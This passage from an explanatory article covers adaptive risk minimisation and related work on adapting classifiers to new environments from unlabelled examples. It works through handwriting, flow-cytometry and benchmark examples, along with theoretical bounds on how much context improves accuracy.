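# Adaptive risk minimisation: training a model to adapt to a new environment from unlabelled examples

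## What problem does adaptive risk minimisation address?

Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) trains machine-learning models to work on data from a source absent from their training data, such as a new hospital or a new person's handwriting. An ARM model uses a set of unlabelled examples from the new source to adjust its predictions. Training repeats this adjustment on one known source after another and scores the adjusted predictions against the true labels. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues proposed the method in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, a 2020 preprint from UC Berkeley and Stanford. A revised version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

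### One shape, two readings

The 2021 paper opens with an example from handwriting recognition. A developer trains a model on characters from past users and then releases it to new ones. One new user writes a shape that could be a "2" with a loop or a double-storey "a", the form used in most printed text, with a small roof over the bowl. Shapes like this are mostly labelled "2" in the training data, so a conventionally trained model predicts "2", but this user meant "a".

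The writer's other characters help show whether the ambiguous one is a "2" or an "a". Zhang and colleagues show a batch of 50 unlabelled characters by the same person, in which the other 2s have no loops and the other a's are double-storey. A human reader who looked over the batch would probably settle on "a" without needing any labels. On their project page, they report that a model trained with ARM answered "2" when given a batch of only two characters, but changed its answer to "a" when given all 50. Most of the other changed answers they found in this data set also involved lookalikes, such as "l" and "I", though they could not interpret every case.

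This approach is appealing in practice because nobody has to label examples from the new writer. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post, Zhang notes that a transcription product could ask each user for feedback, but users may find this cumbersome, which may hurt the product. Users supply unlabelled writing anyway, a sentence or a paragraph at a time.

### Environments and how they differ

Each writer in the example is an *environment*: one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A hospital can be an environment, and so can a camera or a city. (The literature has several words for this. The NeurIPS paper has "domain" and the preprint has "group".)

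An environment consists of an input distribution and a labelling rule. The *input distribution*, p(x), is how often each input occurs, ignoring labels. For example, one writer may often produce a looped shape that another rarely does. The *labelling rule*, p(y|x), is the probability of each label given the input, such as the probability that a looped shape from a particular writer is an "a".

*Distribution shift* means that the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y differs between training and test. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) uses the standard names for two pure cases. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, as when fog covers the road but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Concept shift is the reverse. In handwriting recognition, data from different writers can differ in both ways at once.

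People largely agree on what a photograph shows, but changes in the labelling rule are common in other kinds of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes them as prevalent in tabular data, because the table leaves out variables that affect the outcome. In language data, annotators disagree. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, cite a sentence about old people's appearance containing "so much lived life". Of five annotators, two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is an environment, the label varies across the five environments even though the input is identical.

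### Why a single fixed predictor must err

Developers ordinarily train classifiers by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). They pool the training data from all environments and search for the predictor with the lowest average loss. The resulting predictor is fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. ERM relies on the assumption that test data follow the same distribution as training data.

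Suppose three in four writers mean "2" by the looped shape and the rest mean "a". A fixed predictor has to give the same answer for every writer. Its best single answer is "2", which is wrong for a quarter of them. It could instead output a probability of 75% for "2", but that is only right on average, since the correct figure is near 100% for one kind of writer and near zero for the other. More training data or a larger network will not help, because the image does not show which kind of writer drew it.

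This argument has formal versions. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, take any predictor that receives only the input and split its average error across environments into parts. No choice of model can reduce one of these parts, which is the average gap between each environment's own labelling rule and the rule obtained by averaging over environments. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the best classifier varies enough between environments, the best pooled predictor does strictly worse than the best predictor that also receives information about the environment. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem in which identical points have different labels in different groups, and every model that does not adapt misclassifies at least half of the ambiguous points.

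All of this requires the input to be identical in both environments. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* that if each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark at the edge of the image, a fixed network can in principle identify the hospital from the image alone and apply the appropriate rule. Knowing the environment also gives no benefit in theory if one classifier is best for every environment. Zhu and colleagues argue that many popular image benchmarks have such a classifier, which partly explains why most researchers kept working on fixed predictors.

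### Two responses that keep one predictor

Long before ARM, researchers tried to make fixed predictors more robust to distribution shift. Most of their methods use the training environments in one of two ways.

One approach is to learn *invariant features*, a representation of the input meant to keep what predicts the label in every environment and drop what is specific to one environment. In domain-adversarial training, for example, a second network is trained to identify an input's environment from its features, while the first network is trained to produce features that make this harder. In invariant risk minimisation, the developer instead looks for features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training environment.

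Slavutsky and Blei illustrate the appeal and the limit of invariance with chest X-rays from several hospitals. If the diagnosis of pneumonia depends only on the underlying disease, it makes sense to keep the features that reflect disease and discard those that reflect a hospital's imaging protocol. But if the hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, two patients with the same lungs may get different diagnoses, and in general no feature of the X-ray can make the hospital irrelevant to the diagnosis. Invariance also doesn't help with the looped shape in handwriting, because the model needs to know what varies between writers.

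The other response is to optimise for the *worst group*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation, as ERM that gives more weight to environments with larger errors. The aim is a high *worst-case accuracy*, meaning accuracy in the environment where the model does worst. This can improve accuracy in a small environment that pooled training would neglect. On the looped shape, though, it can only move the errors from one set of writers to another. Zhang and colleagues also argue that such methods are often too pessimistic, because a model trained for the worst distribution may do poorly on the one it meets. Neither kind of method avoids the error in their toy problem.

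These methods have the advantage of needing only the input itself at test time, so a fixed predictor can classify the first character a new user writes. In the ARM papers, an *adaptive model* is a predictor that takes both the input to classify and a *context*, the set of unlabelled inputs from the same environment that the model receives when it predicts there. The number of inputs in the context is the *context size*, K, which is 50 in the handwriting example. The context lets the model classify the same shape as "2" for one writer and "a" for another, which neither a fixed predictor nor an adaptive model without a context can do.

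Researchers are still looking for ways to combine the two ideas. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, assume that only part of the labelling rule is the same in every environment. They estimate the whole rule in a new environment from the labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from that environment.

### What the learner may see

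Much of the confusion in this literature comes from methods that look alike but assume access to different data. They differ in whether the developer knows which environment each training example came from, whether the learner gets unlabelled inputs from the test environment beyond the one it has to classify, and whether it gets any labelled examples from that environment.

| Setting | Environment labels in training | Unlabelled test inputs | Labelled test inputs |
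|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | No |
| Domain generalisation, usual form | Yes | No | No |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | At least training versus test | Yes, during training | No |
| Test-time adaptation | Not required | Yes, at prediction | No |
| Few-shot meta-learning | Yes, as separate tasks | In some variants | Yes, a few |
| ARM | Yes | Yes, at prediction | No |

An "environment label" here is a tag such as a user number, separate from the label y that the model predicts. Such tags are often easy to get, since many data sets already record the user, time or place.

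*Domain generalisation* is the problem of training on several environments and predicting well in one that contributed no training data. The invariance and worst-group methods usually work in this setting. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* relaxes this by allowing unlabelled inputs from the test environment during training. That helps if there is one known test environment, such as a hospital that has already supplied its scans. It is awkward for a handwriting product, because every new user would be a new environment and might require retraining.

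*Test-time adaptation* uses unlabelled test inputs to change a trained model at the moment of prediction, whether or not the model was trained to be changed in this way. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a network that was not. As batches of test inputs come in, it adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. This requires neither the original training data nor environment labels, so it suits a model that someone else has trained. However, confidence is only a proxy for accuracy, and the network can become more confident in a wrong answer.

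*Meta-learning* trains a model across many tasks so that it adapts well to a new one. In few-shot meta-learning, the model gets a handful of labelled examples from the new task, the support set, and must then label further inputs, the query set. Zhang and colleagues describe their adaptive models as the same arrangement without the support set, so the model gets only the unlabelled query inputs. They acknowledge that this narrows the range of problems it can solve. Without labelled examples, the model cannot detect an arbitrary change in what the labels mean, which labelled examples could reveal even between two environments with identical inputs. Müller and colleagues draw a similar comparison with in-context learning, in which language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, though those examples include the answers, unlike ARM's.

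ARM is therefore a form of test-time adaptation that combines the training approach of meta-learning with the environment labels of domain generalisation. The labels let the developer build each training batch from a single writer's examples, so that adaptation during training resembles adaptation after release. Researchers classify ARM differently. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) counts it as domain generalisation, as its inventors do. But the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves that term for methods with no access to the test inputs, which would exclude ARM.

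Earlier methods had already combined training groups with test batches. In the Stanford AI Lab post, Zhang wrote that he knew of no earlier work that used both. In the NeurIPS paper, however, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge earlier adaptive methods for domain generalisation, including one by Kumagai and Iwata that resembles a version of ARM. They base their claim to novelty on the link to meta-learning, which made it straightforward to devise such methods for deep networks and raw images. The oldest of the earlier methods dates from 2011, when Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott posed the problem of domain generalisation with a predictor that received the new environment's p(x) along with the input. This approach, now known as marginal transfer learning, can succeed only where p(x) carries some information about p(y|x).

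## How can unlabelled inputs say anything about labels?

A page of unlabelled handwriting shows which shapes a writer uses but not what they mean. The shapes can still reveal what an ambiguous one means if writers who use different shapes also mean different things by it. A model can learn that connection from its training environments, where it has labels. In a new environment, it then only needs the unlabelled inputs to work out which training environments the new one resembles.

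### Two types of writer

Suppose writers come in two equally common types, and every writer produces "2" and "a" equally often. One type uses the ambiguous looped shape, called g here, for "2", and the other uses it for "a". Each type writes its remaining character in a shape that only that type uses.

| | Writes "2" as | Writes "a" as | Input distribution p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | g | s1 | half g, half s1 |
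| Type 2 | s2 | g | half g, half s2 |

A fixed predictor can get every s1 and s2 right, since s1 always means "a" and s2 always means "2". But half of all characters are gs, and a g is equally likely to mean "2" or "a". Whichever answer the predictor gives for g, it is wrong half the time, so its overall error is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.

An adaptive model also sees K other characters by the same writer. A single s1 among them shows that the writer is type 1, so g means "2". A single s2 shows that the writer is type 2, so g means "a". If all K characters are gs, they favour neither type, because both types write g half of the time, and the model has to guess. For an error to occur, the character to classify must be a g (probability 1/2), the K others must all be gs (probability 2^-K), and the guess must be wrong (probability 1/2). These events are independent, so

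error = 1/2 × 2^-K × 1/2 = 2^-(K+2).

At K = 0 this is the fixed predictor's 25%. Each further character halves it, to 12.5% at K = 1 and 0.8% at K = 5, without a single label from the new writer. (K leaves out the character to classify here. ARM models usually label a whole batch at once, so K = 5 corresponds to a batch of six.)

### The input distribution as a stand-in for the environment

As K grows, the context gives a better estimate of the writer's input distribution, p(x). *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) builds its method on this distribution. Ideally, a predictor would receive the new environment's joint distribution of inputs and labels, but that includes the unknown labelling rule. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate p(x), so the predictor takes the pair (p(x), x), with p(x) standing in for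 the environment. Statisticians call p(x) the marginal distribution of the inputs, which gives the method its name, *marginal transfer learning*.

Their motivating problem came from flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a sample such as blood. Before a pathologist can look for signs of leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells. Laboratories do this by hand, in a process called gating. An expert views the cells as points on a series of two-dimensional scatter plots and draws a line or polygon on each to exclude unwanted cells. Here each patient is an environment, each cell is an input, and the label is whether the cell is a lymphocyte.

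In all patients, for example, lymphocytes tend to have low values of a measurement called side scatter and high values of a marker called CD45. But the exact position of the cloud of lymphocytes varies with the patient's biology and the equipment, so it is hard to write a small set of fixed rules. Laboratories also have archives of patients whose cells experts have already gated, and these can serve as labelled training environments.

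The problem suits adaptation from unlabelled examples because the expert also works without labels. The pathologist looks at the new patient's unlabelled cloud of points and decides where the boundary should go. If this works, the input distribution and the pathologist's experience of earlier patients must together contain enough information to label the cells.

### Similar inputs from similar environments

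Blanchard, Lee and Scott put the idea into practice with *kernels*, functions that score how similar two objects are. An ordinary kernel classifier, such as a support vector machine, stores training examples with their labels. To classify a new input, it adds up the stored labels (+1 or −1), giving more weight to examples similar to the new input, and the sign of the total is the prediction. Marginal transfer learning does the same with pairs, and the similarity of two pairs is a product:

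similarity of (p1, x1) and (p2, x2) = kP(p1, p2) × kX(x1, x2).

Here kP compares the two input distributions and kX compares the two inputs. Because the scores multiply, a training example has a large influence only if its input resembles the new input and its environment resembles the new environment. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger, 2023) rearranges the formula to show that the result is an ordinary kernel classifier, except that each training example's usual weight is multiplied by the similarity between its environment and the new one. The classifier can therefore adapt to a new patient without retraining.

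The developer has only samples from each environment, so kP is computed from those. It uses a further kernel, which compares single inputs. Averaging that kernel over all pairs with one input from each environment measures how much the two environments overlap. The sum of the corresponding averages within each environment, minus twice the average between them, is a squared distance. A Gaussian function turns this distance into a similarity, which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The Gaussian matters because the plain average is linear in each distribution, and a predictor built on it could not represent every way in which labels might depend on the environment.

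Let the kernel on single inputs be 1 for identical shapes and 0 otherwise. Two characters by writers of the same type match half of the time. Characters by writers of different types match only when both are gs, which happens a quarter of the time. The squared distance between the types is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the distance between two writers of the same type is zero. When a new type 2 writer produces a g, the training gs from type 2 writers, labelled "a", keep their full weight, while those from type 1 writers, labelled "2", lose some of theirs. If the two groups otherwise count equally, the classifier predicts "a".

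Setting kP to 1 for every pair of environments removes the adaptation and leaves ordinary pooled training. This is a controlled baseline, because the two classifiers differ only in whether they use the input distribution.

### When the input distribution is enough

The journal version, by Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, gives the theory in more detail. It treats environments as random draws from some distribution over environments, such as the population of all writers. An adaptive model f has a loss on each example, and its *adaptive risk* is the average loss over both environments and examples:

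adaptive risk of f = E_environment [ E_(x, y) [ loss( f(p(x), x), y ) ] ].

The inner average is over the inputs and labels of one environment, and the outer average is over environments. This risk is idealised because the model receives p(x) itself. In practice the model receives a context instead, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that the resulting risk approaches the idealised one as the context grows, if the predictor responds smoothly to changes in p(x) and the loss is well behaved.

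The *Bayes risk* of an environment is the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve there, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment's labelling rule. It is above zero if the labels are partly random. A predictor that achieves the Bayes risk is *Bayes optimal*.

Lemma 9 of the 2021 paper applies when p(x) determines p(y|x), meaning that a function F maps any environment's input distribution to its labelling rule. In that case, the adaptive model with the lowest adaptive risk is Bayes optimal in every environment, except possibly a set of environments with total probability zero.

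The proof starts from the fact that no model can have a risk below the Bayes risk in any environment, so no adaptive risk can be below the average Bayes risk. One adaptive model achieves this average by applying F to p(x) to obtain the labelling rule, then using the best predictor for that rule. The model with the lowest adaptive risk must therefore achieve it too. Since that model can't do better than the Bayes risk in one environment to make up for doing worse in another, it must match the Bayes risk in almost all of them.

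The two types of writer satisfy the condition. An input distribution that contains s1 belongs to type 1, one that contains s2 belongs to type 2, and each type has one labelling rule. Both types have a Bayes risk of zero, which is the limit of 2^-(K+2) as K grows.

Zhang and colleagues use the lemma to justify training ARM models to minimise adaptive risk. They explain that the condition holds if and only if an expert, much like the pathologist, could label an environment's inputs correctly knowing only their distribution. "Correctly" is slightly too strict, because the lemma also allows labels with some randomness, as long as p(x) fixes the probabilities.

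The lemma does not guarantee that context will help, since its condition also holds when every environment has the same labelling rule. It also does not guarantee that a model can learn F. If no two writers have the same input distribution, then p(x) identifies the writer, and some F exists even if the labelling rule changes erratically from writer to writer. A model trained on a limited number of writers could not learn an erratic F. To make useful predictions from limited data, the model needs environments with similar input distributions to have similar labelling rules.

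The product kernel builds in this assumption by giving nearby environments similar weights. Holzleitner and colleagues make the relation explicit. They fit a separate predictor in each training environment and then learn a linear map from input distributions to predictors, which lets them prove finite-sample error bounds. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) relies on a similar principle. It keeps a fixed classifier for each training environment and stores a "fingerprint" of that environment's style (the features that vary between environments). It then compares the new environment's unlabelled inputs with the fingerprints and changes only how much weight each classifier gets.

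### When the input distribution is not enough

Adaptation no longer helps in the two-writer example if both types of writer produce the same inputs. Suppose type 1 writers only write "2", type 2 writers only write "a", and both use g. Every page is then a row of gs, so the two types have the same p(x) and no amount of context distinguishes them. An adaptive model is wrong half of the time, just like a fixed predictor, while someone who knew the writer's type would make no errors.

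The context can also be useless when pages are varied. Suppose type 1 writers draw "2" as g and "a" as another shape, s, while type 2 writers do the reverse. Each writer then produces half gs and half s's, so the context doesn't show which type the writer is. This resembles a standard few-shot learning benchmark, in which each task contains a few classes of images and the class numbers may be shuffled from task to task, so two tasks can contain the same images with different numbering. Zhang and colleagues exclude such benchmarks from the scope of ARM for this reason. A few-shot learner would need only one labelled character to tell the two types of writer apart.

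Blanchard and colleagues describe the worst case more generally as one in which the labelling rule is independent of the input distribution. Even if input distributions differ greatly between environments, knowing an environment's distribution doesn't help the model predict its labelling rule. The model's best answer for any given x depends only on the average labelling rule, which is the same whatever the context, so the best adaptive model is no better than the best pooled one.

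Real problems can lie anywhere between this case and the one covered by Lemma 9. The table below compares the lowest possible error with no context, with unlimited context and with knowledge of the writer's type. In the last row, half of the writers follow the original example and the other half write only gs.

| Writers | No context | Unlimited context | Type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 0% | 0% |
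| Only g | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Same two shapes, reversed meanings | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal mix of original and only g | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |

In the mixed population, context removes every error for the first half of the writers and none for the second.

The errors can never increase from left to right, and Zhu and colleagues prove this for any partial information about an environment. They also bound the gap in error between partial and full information, which Lemma 9 does not determine when its condition fails. The gap is at most the probability that the best predictor with partial information and the best one with full information disagree. It is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the fully informed predictor's margin, which is the difference in probability between its top two labels. When the two shapes have reversed meanings, the predictors disagree half of the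 time and the margin is always 1, so both bounds are 50%, as in the table. If the labels are nearly random, the predictors can disagree often but have similar error rates.

### How much p(x) reveals in practice

Blanchard and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data that satisfy the condition of Lemma 9. In each environment, the points fill an ellipse tilted at a random angle, and a point's label depends on which side of the long axis it lies. The tilt, which determines the labels, can therefore be estimated from unlabelled points. With 256 training environments, marginal transfer learning had an error of 1.3% when each environment contained 256 points and 32% when each contained only 8.

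Pooled training stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. This baseline is surprisingly weak. The long axis is always within 45 degrees of vertical, so a fixed vertical line through the centre should classify more than half of the points correctly in every environment. The method's error of 1.3% is therefore better evidence that it works than the size of the gap between it and pooled training.

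On real problems, p(x) settles less. The table gives results from both papers, using the largest training sets for the 2021 experiments.

| Problem | Environment | Measure | Pooled | With p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying lymphocytes (2011) | Patient | Error | 2.32% | 2.29% |
| Separating two classes of cells (2021) | Patient | Error | 9.33% | 8.63% |
| Matching radio signals to one of two satellites (2021, simulated) | Launch | Error | 5.14% | 4.08% |
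| Scoring Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings (2021) | Patient | Root mean square error | 11.84 | 7.5 |

The 2011 result, from 10 training patients and 25 test patients, is a difference of only 0.03 percentage points, which would matter little in a clinic even if it were reliable. Lymphocytes have similar properties in everyone, so a fixed predictor already did well and adaptation had little to correct. The gain from adaptation is much larger for Parkinson's symptoms, where voices differ from person to person, but it depends on having enough training data. The pooled predictor was slightly better with only 10 patients and 20 recordings from each (13.64 against 13.78), and it was also better with the smallest satellite training set.

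Product reviews are a harder test of the expert criterion. Zhang and colleagues judge that p(x) determines the labelling rule throughout WILDS, a collection of data sets with realistic distribution shifts. In one of these data sets, the task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review. Two reviewers may write similar text and give different ratings, and it is not obvious that an expert could infer a reviewer's standards from unrated reviews. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy on new reviewers rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty in the first figure. A larger context or a better model might extract more, but so far a reviewer's writing seems to reveal only a little about how they rate products.

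## For which kinds of shift does context help?

A context can improve a prediction only if it adds information about the environment that the input lacks and that is relevant to the label. Müller and colleagues turn these requirements into criteria that a developer can check before choosing an adaptive model. Zhu and colleagues work out how much the extra information improves accuracy.

### Three criteria

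The criteria use *mutual information*. I(A; B | C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to one fifty-fifty question, and it is zero if B adds nothing. Let X be the input to classify, Y its label, E its environment and S a context of K other inputs from that environment. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Müller and colleagues give these criteria:

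- The context informs the label: I(Y; S | X) > 0. Someone who has the input can predict its label better after seeing the context.
- The context informs the environment: I(E; S | X) > 0. The context helps to identify where the input came from, beyond what the input itself reveals.
- The environment informs the label: I(Y; E | X) > 0. Someone who has the input can predict its label better after learning its environment.

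By their Theorem 2.1, once the input X is known, the context S can inform the label Y only if S informs the environment E and E informs Y. The proof assumes that the context is connected to the label only through the environment, so further unlabelled inputs are no use to someone who already knows the environment. Information cannot grow as it passes along such a chain, so I(Y; S | X) is at most I(E; S | X) and at most I(Y; E | X). If either of those bounds is zero, the context is useless.

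In the two-writer example, the environment is the writer's type. The type adds information about the label only when the character is a g, which happens half of the time. It then determines which of two equally likely labels is correct, so I(Y; E | X) is half a bit. A context of K characters reveals the type unless all K are gs, so I(E; S | X) and I(Y; S | X) are both 1/2 × (1 − 2^-K) bits, which is a quarter of a bit at K = 1 and approaches half a bit as K grows.

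The two necessary conditions are not sufficient. The paper's counterexample, simplified here to round numbers, has three environments. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in environments 1 and 2, and between 1 and 3 in environment 3. The labelling rules of environments 1 and 2 differ for inputs below 1, but all three environments share the same rule above 1. Both conditions hold, because context helps to distinguish environment 3 from the other two, and knowing the environment helps to predict the label of an input below 1. But inputs below 1 come only from environments 1 and 2, which no context can distinguish because their inputs have the same distribution. Above 1, context helps to identify the environment, but the label doesn't depend on the environment.

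Theorem 2.1 also shows that if the context identifies the environment exactly, then it is informative about the label whenever the environment is. Exact identification isn't necessary, since under Lemma 9 it is enough for p(x) to determine the labelling rule. For example, a model doesn't need to distinguish between two writers with the same habits.

### Sorting shifts by the criteria

Under pure covariate shift, such as fog on the road, context cannot improve the best possible predictor, because the environment adds no information about the label once the input is known (I(Y; E | X) = 0). Context may still help a model that falls short of the best. Under pure concept shift, the relationship between input and label depends on the environment, but context does not help because p(x) is the same in every environment, so the unlabelled examples cannot identify which one they came from.

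Context is useful between these extremes. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, describes several such cases, including *prior probability shift*, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. At a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, 14% of tests are positive, and about a third of the patients who test positive are ill. At a clinic where half are ill, 50% of tests are positive, and 90% of the patients who test positive are ill. The best prediction for a patient who tests positive is therefore "healthy" at the first clinic and "ill" at the second. A model can tell the two clinics apart by the share of tests that are positive, which can be measured without any diagnoses.

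A change in measurement can work similarly. When a camera moves from a bright place to a dark one, the same pixel value no longer means the same thing. Storkey notes that software can estimate the correction without labels by comparing the distribution of pixel values with a reference distribution.

Müller and colleagues single out *source component shift* as the kind of shift in which all three criteria can hold. In Storkey's definition, the data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions of the sources vary between training and test. For example, a shop may get the same product from several factories, in proportions that depend on its supply chain. Müller and colleagues treat each source as an environment that affects both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels.

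| Shift | What differs between environments | Does the labelling rule change? | Do unlabelled inputs reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Input distribution only | No | Yes, but it does not matter |
| Concept shift | Labelling rule only | Yes | No |
| Prior probability shift | Proportions of the classes | Yes, for ambiguous inputs | Yes, if the classes look different |
| Change in measurement | How a device records inputs | Often | Often |
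| Source component shift | Inputs and labelling rule together | Yes | If the sources' inputs differ enough |

Context also helps less when the sources' inputs do not overlap. Storkey points out that there is then less reason to model the shift, because each input could have come from only one source. Context is most useful when a single input could have come from several environments but a set of inputs is enough to identify the right one.

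Müller and colleagues built a toy data set with this property, based on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The task is to predict a number y from a number x in five environments with 10,000 points each. Within each environment, y rises with x. But environments with higher values of x have lower values of y on average, so a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. An input of x = 2.5 could belong to any of three environments, and the right prediction depends on which.

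Each model was trained on four environments and tested on the fifth, with each environment left out in turn. A linear model with a context did much better than one without, both in familiar environments and in the new one. It did nearly as well as a model given the true environment label. However, the fixed linear model is a weak baseline. A single input x was enough to identify the environment at least 85% of the time, so a flexible fixed predictor could follow the rising trend within each environment, which a straight line cannot do. Similar results were reported for non-linear models, although some of these extrapolated badly when the new environment lay at one end of the range.

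A second experiment used generated images of squares and circles. The model had to estimate an object's true size, which was its apparent size plus a constant that depended on the environment, much as microscopes might differ in calibration. The average background colour also differed slightly between environments. The environment could be identified from one image only 44% to 50% of the time, but from a context of 128 images at least 98% of the time. Context again substantially improved predictions in both familiar and new environments.

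### How much accuracy is at stake

Mutual information does not measure how many answers will change. Suppose a shape means "2" 60% of the time for one writer and 90% for another. Knowing the writer gives information about the label and improves the probability the model assigns to "2", but accuracy stays the same because "2" is the best answer for both writers.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues, in a paper from October 2025 that they revised in February 2026, compare the Bayes risks of three kinds of predictor. The pooled predictor receives only the input x. The informed predictor also receives m, some partial information about the environment, such as a context or a written description. The fully informed predictor knows the environment itself. Since a predictor can always ignore extra information,

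R_pool ≥ R_informed ≥ R_full.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the first of these gaps. It has the same form as their bound on the gap between partial and full information, but uses the informed predictor's margin:

average of (margin × disagreement) ≤ R_pool − R_informed ≤ probability of disagreement.

Disagreement is 1 when the best pooled and best informed predictors give different answers and 0 when they give the same one. To prove the theorem, take a single x and m. If the two predictors agree, they are equally likely to be right, so the gain is 0. If they disagree, the informed predictor is right with the probability of the top label, and the pooled predictor is right with at most the probability of the runner-up, so the gain is at least the margin and at most 1. Averaging over all x and m gives both bounds.

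Zhu and colleagues use the term *posterior drift* for problems in which the best classifier varies substantially between environments. They define it with two numbers. The margin must always be at least γ. And if someone draws an input and then independently draws two values of m that could accompany it, the best answers for those two values must differ with probability at least ε. Theorem 2 then guarantees that

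R_pool − R_informed ≥ γε/2.

The factor of 1/2 arises because the pooled predictor disagrees with the informed one at least half as often as two informed answers disagree with each other. For a given input, let π be the probability that the informed predictor gives the same answer as the pooled one, so the two differ with probability 1 − π. Two independently drawn informed answers differ with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π), which is at most twice the probability that the informed and pooled predictors differ.

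We can check the bound on the two-writer example. Let m be the writer's type. Knowing m makes the label certain, so γ = 1. The two types give different answers only for a g, which occurs half of the time, and two independently drawn types differ half of the time, so ε = 1/4. The guaranteed gain is therefore 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5%, half the actual gain of 25%. Theorem 1 is exact here. Its bounds are both 25% because the pooled predictor disagrees with the informed one on a quarter of all characters, always with a margin of 1.

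If m is a context of K characters, Theorem 2 guarantees nothing, however large K is, because the context might consist entirely of gs, which would leave the model with a tie and a margin of zero. Theorem 1 still gives the right answer because it averages the margins rather than using the smallest one. With one context character, for example, its lower bound is 12.5%, which equals the gain found earlier. The guarantee of γε/2 is therefore more useful when information about an environment is reliable than when it comes from a small sample, as it often does in ARM.

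### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

The gap in Theorem 1 is zero when the same classifier is best in every environment. Zhu and colleagues call this a *universal Bayes classifier* and argue that it explains why specialised domain generalisation methods rarely improve much on ERM. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, no specialised method beat well-tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average, and later studies reached similar conclusions. Most of the standard benchmarks consist of images whose style changes while their labels do not. The classifier that is best on the pooled data is then also best for each style, and ERM is already optimising for it.

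This explains why information about the environment adds nothing in the ideal case. It explains less fully why other fixed predictors fail to beat ERM. Real training sets are limited, and a benchmark may have only three training environments, so another method could in principle generalise better to a fourth.

Müller and colleagues tested two of these benchmarks directly. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. With art paintings held out, a model could tell which of the other three styles a single image belonged to 99.7% of the time, so a context could add almost nothing. The context-aware model did no better than the baseline.

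OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, fails for a different reason. With product images held out, the model identified the environment from one image 86.2% of the time, and a context of four images raised this to 98.5%. But even the true environment label did not help a model to recognise the objects. The context informed the environment, but the environment did not inform the label. (The paper's main text swaps the two criteria at this point, while its figure caption has them the right way round.)

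Both tests used fixed features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and a weaker model might have benefited from context. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs in one environment lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1, while inputs in the other lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. A flexible predictor can learn both rules without being given the environment, because the inputs never overlap. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so if 60% of inputs come from the first environment, its error is at least 20%. If it is also given the environment, it can move the threshold and make no errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of advantage disappears as the models become more expressive.

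They looked for the same pattern on PACS by giving a linear classifier a short description of each image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", along with features from a pretrained model in the CLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3 family. The table shows the gain in average accuracy from the description, in percentage points.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
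| DINOv2 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| DINOv3 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 0.80 |

In every family, the largest model gains less than the smallest, as the theory predicts. The gain declines steadily with model size except at the middle DINOv3 model, whose gain comes almost entirely from the test on photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. Part of the decline occurs because larger models have fewer errors left to correct. In the DINOv3 family, the description removed about 20% of the smallest model's errors and 17% of the largest model's, so the two models differ much less by this measure than in percentage points gained.

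### Reviewers and annotators

Posterior drift is easier to find outside computer vision. In tabular data, it often comes from missing variables, and unlabelled rows may not reveal what is missing. The method in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* can therefore also take written information about the environment.

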